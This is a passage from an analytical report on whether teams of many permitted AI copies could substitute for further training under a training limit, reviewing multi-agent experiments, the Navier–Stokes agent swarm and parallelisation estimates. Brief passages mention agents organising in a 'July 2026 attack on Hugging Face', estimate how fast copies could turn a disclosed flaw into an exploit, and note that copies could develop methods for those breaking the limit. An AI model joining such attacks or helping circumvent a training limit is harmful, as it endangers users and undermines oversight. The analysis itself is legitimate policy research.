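| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 52% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The team and the 33 independent agents have the same average but succeed at different games. Teams completed LP85 in 13 of 20 trials, while no solo trial did. A single agent might have as much as a 5 per cent chance on that game, but five independent agents would then complete it only about a fifth of the time, so the teams' result is hard to explain by luck. The independent agents make up the difference on AR25 and SB26, where each estimate depends on one success in 64 trials. If either of those successes had been a failure, matching the team would have taken all 64 agents,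 so the figure of 33 is very uncertain.

On a broader measure, the furthest level reached, teams of five did better than the best of five independent agents on 18 games and worse on seven. Their largest gain was 4.3 levels, on the game LP85, and their largest loss was less than one level.

Teams had two advantages besides the shared notes. The software paused any agent that got ahead until its teammates caught up or dropped out, and the agent could think and read during the pause. Independent agents had no such pauses. Teams also used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. Extra tokens alone don't explain the result, though, because the 33 independent agents used several times as many tokens as the team of five.

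Agents that shared their findings were behind independent agents until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. On the two games where the researchers varied the budget, a team of five that split one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.

### Why sharing can beat repetition

Suppose a task has three stages. One agent would need 2, 9 and 3 hours for them, and another would need 8, 1 and 6. If they work independently, the faster agent finishes after 14 hours. If each agent shares its solution to a stage as soon as it finds one, they finish after 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 hours.

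Park and colleagues express this generally for *k* agents and *m* stages, where $X_{ij}$ is the time agent *i* needs for stage *j*:

$$T_{\text{alone}} = \min_{i \le k} \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i \le k} X_{ij}$$

Independent agents succeed only if one of them completes every stage in time. A team can use a different agent's solution at each stage, so its advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose each stage takes an agent one hour on average, with the random waiting times the researchers assume, and five agents have five hours to complete a ten-stage task. A team that shares its progress will almost certainly finish, while the chance that at least one independent agent finishes is about 15 per cent. With twenty stages and ten hours, the independent agents' chance falls below 2 per cent.

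This matters for the hardest-problems standard. A single permitted copy might almost never solve a problem from start to finish, and running it thousands of times might not help much. A team could still solve it if at least one copy can get through each stage and the team can tell when it has. But the team remains stuck if no copy can complete one of the stages.

The calculation also assumes that the agents keep searching independently after each exchange. If all five follow the same idea in the same way, they do no better than one agent. If a task has only one stage that anyone can check, the two formulas give the same time, so sharing brings no benefit.

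The researchers offer the model only as an illustration, and one of their own results departs from it. In the model, a single agent given five times as long does exactly as well as five agents that share. But on LP85, a single agent with five times the usual allowance of moves peaked at 10 per cent, while the team completed the game 65 per cent of the time. Current agents often get stuck and stay stuck, and five agents with separate contexts are probably less likely to hold the same mistaken belief about how a game works. In principle, one mind with enough time may still be able to do whatever a comparable group can, as *Superintelligence 5* suggests.

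### Combining partial ideas

Sharing also helped with longer engineering problems. In one, agents wrote programs to pack irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle. A scorer ran each program on 70 hidden cases and returned the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled. In three-hour runs with Sonnet 4.6, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best of 60 lone agents scored 0.883. Both groups used the same number of agent-hours. The previous record was 0.894. Park and colleagues report the best runs, so these scores show what a group can reach but not how often.

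In the record run, one agent proposed placing each shape where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description in the log, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and made it try every orientation of each shape. A third agent also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The best agent working alone had tried the contact idea too but never got it to work as well, so the second agent's programming mattered as much as the idea.

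The other problem was to write the smallest program that reads handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a team for 96 hours and produced a program of 1,957 bytes. The best of four copies working independently produced one of 3,160 bytes. The best human design that the researchers knew of took 2,461 bytes when they rebuilt it in the same format. There was only one team run, but according to the log, the agents improved the program by combining their work. One agent had a design of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its design with a teammate's more compact final layer, which it would not have had if working alone, and reached 1,959 bytes. The teammate then saved two more bytes by rearranging some of the stored values.

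### Many small teams

Wang and colleagues asked how to organise a larger number of agents. They gave each team a forum where agents could post notes, scan the titles and open any note in full. The software attached the author's best score to each note. As in Park's teams, no agent had an assigned role, and agents could ignore the forum.

With 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. Scores were 27 per cent higher on average. Six of the tasks show how much the effect varied:

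| Task | Best of 10 alone | One team of 10, average | Best of 100 alone | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph (points) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof (points) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| GPU program for an attention layer (calls per millisecond) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution (points) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
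| Placing advertisements on a grid (points) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| GPU program for generating text (tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

On the formal proof and the attention-layer program, an average team of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents. On the advertisements, lone agents came close to the best score any method reached, so teams had little room to improve on it. Teams did worse on the text-generation program because most attempts failed completely and the agents had hardly any progress to share.

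The result for small teams follows from the formula for the best of *N* attempts, with a team as one attempt. If a budget of *B* agents pays for *B*/*k* teams of size *k*, the expected best score is

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of one team's score. On the graph task, lone agents averaged 52.1, and the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for the best of ten. The higher average far outweighs the smaller number of attempts. If the two standard deviations were equal, teams of ten would need an average about one standard deviation higher to win with 100 agents, and only 0.73 higher with 1,000.

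One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from choosing the best of several. It wins only if its average score is high enough, and on all four tasks where the researchers tried teams that large, the average score dropped as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on those tasks. On two of them, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working alone.

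The evidence about large teams is thin, because the researchers had only one or two runs of 100 agents on each task. The forum may also have affected the large teams' results. In teams of 64 or 100, its index listed only the newest titles and the ones an agent had not yet read, while members of small teams could see the whole list. Ten was not always the best size, since two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100 on the graph task.

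A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teamwork. Its teams clearly beat lone agents on the groundwater task and the attention-layer program, but three of the eight tasks were ties and lone agents had a small lead on the formal proof. When a single agent already does well, its teammates' findings add little. Sharing therefore seems most useful on tasks that are hard for a model but not so hard that every attempt fails.

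### Why a manager made teams worse

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with an orchestrator, an agent that assigned work to the other nine and received their reports. The nine did not communicate directly with each other. These teams did worse than both teams with a forum and independent agents, whatever the budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten teams with an orchestrator scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. The nine agents had to wait for instructions, and they learned of a teammate's discovery only if the orchestrator passed it on.

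In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, teams with an orchestrator usually did better than independent ones, probably in part because some of the tasks, such as financial analysis, were easy to divide among agents. In the three tasks here, every agent could attempt the whole problem and a program scored the results, so an orchestrator had less to contribute. The orchestrator was also the same 27-billion-parameter model as its workers, and a better planner might have helped more.

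In five of 707 forum runs, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout, although nobody had appointed it leader. In one of these runs, which the researchers studied closely, the agent took over the planning minutes after a teammate had found a promising region. It divided up the search, settled a dispute with a single test and queued the next steps. It also kept one teammate mostly waiting for about fifty minutes. The team finished fourth of ten teams of the same size.

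### Duplicated work and copying

Agents with identical weights tend to think of the same next step, so they waste effort unless they know what the others are doing. On the groundwater task, each agent could submit an answer only once every two minutes, so repeated guesses used up time. In 86 per cent of teams on this task, agents began announcing experiments before running them, though nobody had told them to. Once one agent did this, 88 per cent of its teammates followed.

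The announcements only partly worked. In two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, 43 per cent of the announcements reserved an untried setting that the agent then tested within two minutes. A third named a setting that a teammate had tested minutes earlier. A program that refused repeated settings would have prevented those repeats, just as the numbered folders prevented two of Park's agents from claiming the same number.

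Copying a good result is harder to manage, because a team needs some copying. In one team of nine working on the same task, six of the other eight members resubmitted a newly found solution within ten minutes. By the end, eight of the nine had the same score. Copying spreads a discovery quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one. Separate teams limit the damage, since a bad idea that takes over one team's forum can't reach the other nine forums.

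Very small teams may have too little to share. Two agents that used a forum for six hours on the graph task scored 57.4 on average, while the better of two independent agents scored 57.6. Nearly all the benefit came from having a second attempt.

### Tests in which teams gained little

Park and colleagues found no advantage from sharing on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time, and a team of two succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4 per cent of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to a lack of reliable feedback, since the official checks run only after the agents have finished. On a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the agents had a test that checked whether people could subscribe but not whether they received messages or could unsubscribe.

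The difference of 1.7 percentage points amounts to one or two tasks, and it comes from only two team trials of each task. The comparison also favours the independent agents by giving them credit if either answer is right, although a user would need to know which one to keep. The team delivers a single result. For a user who can't check the answers, the team does better, at 60.7 per cent against 52.5 per cent, but costs about twice as much.

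*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports another negative result. The study used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an earlier generation. A planner suggested goals, an executor chose every action, and a critic commented when the executor seemed stuck. The team's results did not differ significantly from a single agent's on either of two tests. The team succeeded on 76.9 per cent of 134 household tasks in a text-based game, compared with 75.4 per cent for the single agent. On a simulated shopping task, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245.

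The equal cost in the title refers to the number of model calls the researchers allowed for improving each system's prompts. In the test on household tasks, the team of agents gained nothing measurable even though it made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. However, the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The two systems had different outcomes on only 16 tasks, so the true difference could be about six points above or below the measured one.

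This experiment doesn't contradict the results for shared memory, because only the executor acted, so there were no discoveries from parallel attempts to share. A household task took about 18 steps. The planner's advice changed the executor's next action 14 per cent of the time, and the critic's advice changed it 41 per cent of the time. The result is evidence against giving copies of a small model different roles, but it is little evidence about whether pooling the results of long searches helps.

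In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a team led by GPT-5.4 scored 48.8 on questions about large collections of documents, compared with 20.7 for best-of-*N*. The best-of-*N* attempts came from GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of teamwork. Claude Haiku 4.5 offers a somewhat closer comparison. It averaged 23.8 over eight kinds of task when it worked alone and 33.1 when it led a team, though the team could include other models. It did worse as a leader than alone on two of the eight, which involved downloading the right files and tracing the causes of software failures. More expensive runs didn't reliably score higher either. On five of the eight kinds of task, some cheaper systems were already close to the best.

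According to Park and colleagues' summary of an Anthropic test, agents that coordinated found more security flaws in software than independent agents did, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Samway and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol coding teams also did better than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much.

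### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether agents can measure their progress while they work. A team can use level completion, packing density or program size to decide which discovery to build on. When agents estimated quantities without such a measure, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, discussion made them agree but didn't make them much more accurate. Agents can't tell from a shared log alone which of two conflicting claims is right. Independent attempts also do best on tasks with a good checker, so sharing extends what copies can do in those fields more than it makes them useful in new ones.

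The budget matters nearly as much. On ARC-AGI-3, sharing began to help only after about 400,000 output tokens per agent. On the digit-reading program, it began to help after about an hour and 100,000 tokens across the whole team. Kim and colleagues allowed about 4,800 tokens for a whole attempt, and their teams often lost to single agents. A team that stops so early has used tokens on coordination without having had time to benefit from it. A government that wanted permitted copies to solve one important problem would have no reason to stop that early.

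Agents in teams can also cost more to run than the same number working alone. Members of Wang's teams used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as lone agents, depending on the task, so 100 agents in teams could use as many tokens as 220 working alone. On the formal proof, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 and had almost stopped improving, so another 120 would have been unlikely to reach the teams' 54.8. On the advertisements, the teams used more tokens and scored half a point higher.

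### Does a model have to learn to cooperate?

Developers can train models to work in teams, but a permitted model might not have had that training. The experiments here did not change any model's weights, and Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B gained from sharing with only about a page of instructions. A permitted model at least as capable could probably gain something the same way. Neither study compared a model before and after teamwork training, so it is unclear how much larger the gain could be with it.

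Teams can get some of what they need from written advice instead of training. Gao and colleagues had a model read the records of earlier team runs and write notes for future orchestrators. The notes described good ways to divide a task, small practical tricks, and the strengths and weaknesses of each available model. When they gave notes from GPT-5.4's runs to four other models, scores improved in 14 of 16 cases. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for long reports rose from 40.5 to 51.4.

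These gains may not carry over fully to a team of permitted copies. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the advice may suit only its tasks. GPT-5.4 was also the best orchestrator in the study, and a permitted model would have to learn from its own runs or from people. The most valuable notes were about which model to choose for a job, and a team of identical copies has no such choice.

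Other weaknesses may be harder to fix with instructions. Wang's agents announced experiments that a teammate had just run, even though they could read the forum, and larger teams settled too early on one solution. Training might teach a model to check the log before acting or to keep pursuing an unpopular idea. Park and colleagues mention studies in which researchers trained only a coordinator, which assigned work to other models whose weights stayed fixed. A rule that forbids only very large training runs might allow someone to train a small coordinator for permitted copies, but a rule against all further training would not. Under either rule, a model would keep whatever it had learned about teamwork before the ban.

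## Do hundreds or thousands of copies give better results, or the same results sooner?

The experiments on shared findings used at most 100 agents per team, but companies now put thousands on one problem. A larger group might reach the same result as a smaller one sooner, or it might reach a result that the smaller one never would. Researchers can tell which by letting the smaller group run for longer. If ten agents catch up with 100 after a few extra hours, the other 90 saved time, but if the ten level off at a lower score, the larger group produced a better result.

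### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

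On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it doesn't always.

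Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. This early success led OpenAI's researchers to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

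GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Lean confirmed the proof, but mathematicians still had work to do on the 166-page paper. Lean's main limitation is that it can't show whether the statement it checked is the same as the official problem.

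The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million, which many companies and any state could pay.

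Noam Brown, who studies groups of agents at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents. Understanding AI reports that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tried a smaller group on the same problem because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the new model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

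Brown has worked on multi-agent systems for years, so he had no obvious reason to play them down, though his employer does have a reason to praise its new model. The Euler result supports him. A hundred agents settled that famous question in 50 hours, which is 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But it is hard to say what percentage of the credit belongs to the model and what percentage to the number of copies. If one copy of the new model would have needed decades, and 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed, then OpenAI needed both the new model and many copies of it to get a proof in four days.

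People contributed too. OpenAI's researchers began after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, which suggested that at least some of the Millennium problems could be solved. The researchers also decided which problem to concentrate on and when to pass ideas between groups. To judge a limit on training, the most useful comparison would have been 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra with the same help, but OpenAI reports no such run.

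### How long a smaller group might have taken

Economists who study research assume that *N* workers make progress $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many workers make progress twice as fast. Lower values mean that workers get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work, so economists also call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 copies of a model make progress 100 times as fast as one copy. If λ is 0.7, they make progress about 630 times as fast.

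Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this is close to economists' estimates for teams of people. The table uses his range to estimate how long smaller groups would have needed for the Navier–Stokes run, assuming that 10,000 agents worked on it for the full 88 hours.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
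| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 3 months | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years | 100 years |

A lower λ means that more of the large group's effort was wasted, so a smaller group loses less. If λ is 0.5, the 10,000 agents used 100 times as many agent-hours as one copy working alone would have needed. Under any of these assumptions, 1,000 agents would have finished in less than six weeks.

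The bottom row is the least reliable because it assumes that one copy can keep making progress for years. Current agents often get stuck much sooner, as Wang and colleagues' lone agents did on the graph task. If a single copy would have got stuck on Navier–Stokes, the group reached a result that one copy would not have reached.

λ also probably changes with group size. If 1 per cent of the work is serial, Amdahl's law implies a λ of about 0.5 when a few agents are added to a group of 100, but about 0.09 when they are added to a group of 1,000. An estimate from small groups may therefore be little use for predicting the gains from 10,000 agents.

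### What happens as groups grow

Anthropic has run something close to the missing comparison, though on other tasks. Understanding AI, summarising the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5.5, reports that going from one agent to ten gave the biggest improvement and that larger groups added much less. When every group had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

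This looks like the same result sooner. On Ord's range for λ, ten agents need three to five times as long as 100 to do the same amount of work, which is a modest slowdown given that they use a tenth of the chips at any one time. The result would be less informative if ten agents could already get close to the maximum score, because 100 agents could then score only slightly higher, however much better they were.

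The gain from using several agents instead of one varies a great deal. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a single agent in its best setting answered 83.73 per cent of the questions correctly. A multi-agent system answered 86.57 per cent, removing about a sixth of the remaining errors. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a test of Anthropic's research tool in which a multi-agent version did 90.2 per cent better than a single Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025. According to Epoch AI, it helps to have several instances trying different strategies because nobody can predict every step of a complex problem in advance. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but there is much less room for improvement when a single agent already answers five questions in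 six correctly.

Some work has no maximum score, and results add up. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) details the search for software flaws that Park and colleagues mention. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the larger team missed.

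About half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar, so coordination helped mainly by letting agents go where flaws were easiest to find. The choice of model seems to have mattered more. A team of 45 agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, though it may have used fewer tokens.

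Larger groups did worse when agents had to build one thing together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program. The drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The games were consistently bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people couldn't follow. At every group size, the agents lacked a score that measured whether a change made the game more fun.

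Copies also tend to make the same initial choices, so a thousand copies may try far fewer than a thousand ideas. In an early version of that experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the program. When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. They ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

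### A search in which lone agents stayed behind

A recent physics experiment is better evidence that a group can reach results that its members don't reach alone. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied materials in which electrons can act together as if they carried a fraction of an electron's charge. This behavior usually survives only at extremely low temperatures because the energy gap that protects it is small, so the researchers looked for theoretical designs with a larger gap.

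GPT-6 Astra proposed a family of designs, and groups of up to 48 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 searched it. The agents had no manager and shared their results on a message board. A separate program calculated the gap for each design and rejected designs that did not keep the electrons in the right kind of state. The researchers also ran isolated agents with the same tools. The table shows how many times larger the gap became compared with the starting design.

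| Starting design | Best group | Six isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10.8 times | 1.1 to 3.2 times |
| Model 2 | 16.3 times | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times; three found no valid design |

The researchers followed one group of 18 agents closely. One agent found a small gain of 1.3 times by adjusting the amplitude of the electrons' wave functions. Another raised the gain to 2.4 times by adjusting the phase of the wave functions in a particular way. A third combined useful adjustments found by six agents and reached 10.56 times after a long automated search.

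The large gains required changing amplitude and phase together. The group did this in 45 per cent of its requests to the scoring program, and the isolated agents in less than 1 per cent of theirs. In the first two hours, the group tried 38 strategies, about two per agent, while two isolated agents tried 6, an average of three each. Individual agents were therefore no more inventive in the group, but they did better because they used each other's partial results.

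Zhang and colleagues point out that each agent in a group used fewer tokens and fewer calculations than an isolated agent, so the group's better result did not come from each member working longer. The whole group still used far more of both than one isolated agent, so it would be fairer to compare its result with the best of 18 or 48 isolated agents. On model 1, the isolated results are so far from 10.8 that a few dozen more attempts would probably not have closed the gap. On model 2, one of only six isolated agents reached 11.5, so the best of a larger number might have come close to 16.3.

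An isolated agent might still have caught up with enough time, or with a single hint to change amplitude and phase together. None of the six discovered that approach on model 1, which suggests they were stuck and not just slow. Lone agents also got stuck on LP85, the puzzle game that Park and colleagues' teams usually completed.

### Whether larger groups will become more efficient

λ is partly a fact about the task and partly a fact about the agents and the software that connects them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the software as a separate limit. In its account, research progresses according to whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results together. Historically, that technology has developed fast enough that the raw inputs were usually the scarcer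 of the two. If someone suddenly had a million capable agents, the shortage might be the other way round, and adding another million would achieve nothing until people found a better way to organise them.

Under a limit on training, people could keep improving this technology, as Cursor did when it redesigned the team that rebuilt SQLite. Training can improve teamwork too. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Brown called this very difficult, because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents disrupted their work. This training seems to have worked, since hundreds of agents organised themselves into teams and divided up the work in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

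More capable models also lose less accuracy when information is split among agents. Anthropic had four agents discuss a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four pointed to the wrong option, while each decisive fact was given to only one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of four Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models.

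This is discouraging for permitted copies, which are by definition the weaker model. But the stronger of Wang and colleagues' two models gained less from teamwork. Weaker agents have more to gain from another agent's discovery but are worse at recognising and using it.

### The case for steeply diminishing returns

Ramez Naam argues that even a billion copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but he reads the experiments as showing that their ability to solve harder problems grows only logarithmically with their number, or more slowly still. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points to a score, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another five. If growth is slower than that, the second five points would take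 more than a tenfold increase, or might never be reached.

He contrasts this with models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In Davidson and Eth's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to λ of about 1.4, so each additional researcher would add more than the one before. The assumptions are far apart when applied to a large group:

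| Assumption | Effect of doubling the number of copies | 10,000 copies progress like |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, low end (λ = 0.5) | 1.4 times as fast | 100 |
| Ord, high end (λ = 0.7) | 1.6 times as fast | 630 |
| Davidson and Eth (λ = 1) | 2 times as fast | 10,000 |
| Chan and colleagues (λ ≈ 1.4) | 2.6 times as fast | 330,000 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a test score and a rate of progress are different quantities. Suppose that a score rises by *b* points each time the total amount of useful work grows tenfold. If *N* agents work for time *t*, they do $N^\lambda t$ units of useful work, and their score is

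$$a + b\log_{10}(N^\lambda t) = a + b\lambda\log_{10}N + b\log_{10}t$$

where *a* is the score after one unit of work. The score then grows only logarithmically with the number of agents even if λ = 1 and no effort goes to waste. A logarithmic curve may therefore mean that the problems get harder quickly, and not that the agents work together badly. To separate the two, researchers have to compare the gain from ten times as many agents with the gain from ten times as much time. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many agents add half as many points.

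The models that Naam criticises already assume that each software improvement is harder to find than the last, so a flattening score doesn't refute them. Their assumptions about λ are more open to criticism. Ord's estimate of λ is well below 1, and the limited results for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that most of the benefit comes from a small group. Park and colleagues' teams of five matched about 33 lone agents, so small teams can achieve more than the same number of agents working alone, but that is not a reason to expect the same from a team of 10,000.

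Naam also cites figures for OpenAI's researchers, who used 124 times as many tokens per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens counted as extra workers, λ would be about 0.1. But researchers use tokens for many things besides starting experiments. Experiments also need their own chips, so a chip shortage could produce the same figures even if the agents worked together perfectly.

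The weakest part of his case is the extrapolation from groups of up to 100 agents to a billion, and he acknowledges that he has less data than he would like. In the physics search and in Wang and colleagues' forum teams, groups also reached scores that lone agents did not. These results contradict the view that teams only save time, but the groups had at most 100 agents, so the results don't show that thousands of agents do better than dozens.

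Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, was not sure how much Naam's argument matters while the underlying models keep improving at a steady, impressive rate. A limit on training would stop that improvement. Adding copies would then be one of the few ways left to get more from AI, so how much the extra copies help would matter much more.

### When speed amounts to capability

Even if extra copies only save time, the time saved can decide whether a group succeeds. If one copy needs 30 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and most users install a fix within a week, the attack will come too late to affect most users. With λ = 0.5, 19 copies would finish within the week and 900 would finish in a day, but finishing in an hour would take more than 500,000.

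Speed also matters when each result helps with the next. About 100 agents found the Euler solution in 50 hours, and the Navier–Stokes agents could then start from it. On Ord's range for λ, one copy would have needed three to seven weeks for that step. Over a long project with many such steps, a group that finishes each one several times faster will reach problems that a single copy would not reach for years.

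Understanding AI gives AI research as the most important example. Agents that run experiments on how to train AI don't become more intelligent themselves, but they help make the next model more intelligent. Brown doubted that groups of agents would soon make this research 100 times faster, though he did not rule out their making it three times faster. A limit on training would block the next model, but the copies could still accumulate proofs, programs and better tools for themselves. They could also develop untested training methods for anyone who broke the limit or waited for it to end.

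How much finishing sooner matters also depends on how long the limit lasts. Suppose 10,000 copies reach a result in a month and ten copies reach it in three years. If the limit lasts two years, only someone with enough chips to run the larger group can get the result before it ends. If the limit lasts for decades, ten copies are enough. More copies also can't shorten waits that don't depend on thinking, such as the clinical trial for a drug they have designed.

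## Has a group of weaker copies matched a stronger model?

Groups of copies of a weaker model have matched or beaten a stronger model at the same cost on several tasks that a program can score. But in most of these comparisons, the two models were about the same age and differed mainly in size and price. A limit on training would create a different gap, between the best model people could still run and the one developers would otherwise have built years later. Fewer experiments are relevant to that gap, and their results are less favourable to copies.

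### Extra inference in place of a larger model

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues argued that extra inference can improve a model more than extra parameters can. The usual summary of such results, given in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), is that a smaller model with well-allocated computation can match a much larger one on problems the smaller model already solves some of the time. In one such result, reported by Brown and colleagues in 2024, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct beat one attempt by GPT-4o and cost less.

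According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once independent attempts have solved the easy problems, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation, so performance levels off under any practical budget. Stroebl and colleagues showed that even an unlimited budget may not be enough if the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

Developers can prepare for this trade when they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes the training budget and the number of repeated attempts together, which favours overtraining, or training a smaller model on more data than would normally be efficient for its size. A developer who expected a limit on training could, before it took effect, train a model that needs little compute to run, so that many copies could be run.

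Most of this research provides little evidence on the equal-cost standard. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* notes that few studies include the cost of choosing or checking an answer, and that most count samples, tokens or FLOPs instead of money. It also says that researchers have compared a cheap model using extra computation with a stronger model answering once "only in narrow settings".

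### Qwen teams against GPT-5.6 Sol

Wang and colleagues did compare the models in dollars. They compared the teams of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents from their forum experiments with five independent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers call a frontier model, at the same total cost. They used the best result from each side. On eight tasks with enough Sol runs to compare, the Qwen teams won four. The table shows the three wins for which the researchers give scores.

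| Task | Qwen teams for the price of five Sol runs | Best Qwen team | Best of five Sol runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping underground structure from gravity data | 4 | 29.0 | 19.7 |
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 3 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 8 | 52.0 | 47.9 |

The fourth win was on a machine-learning task, choosing which data to label. Sol stayed ahead on the groundwater, advertisement and attention-layer tasks. It also won, by 0.78 to 0.77, on a task that involved spreading the parts of a large model across many chips.

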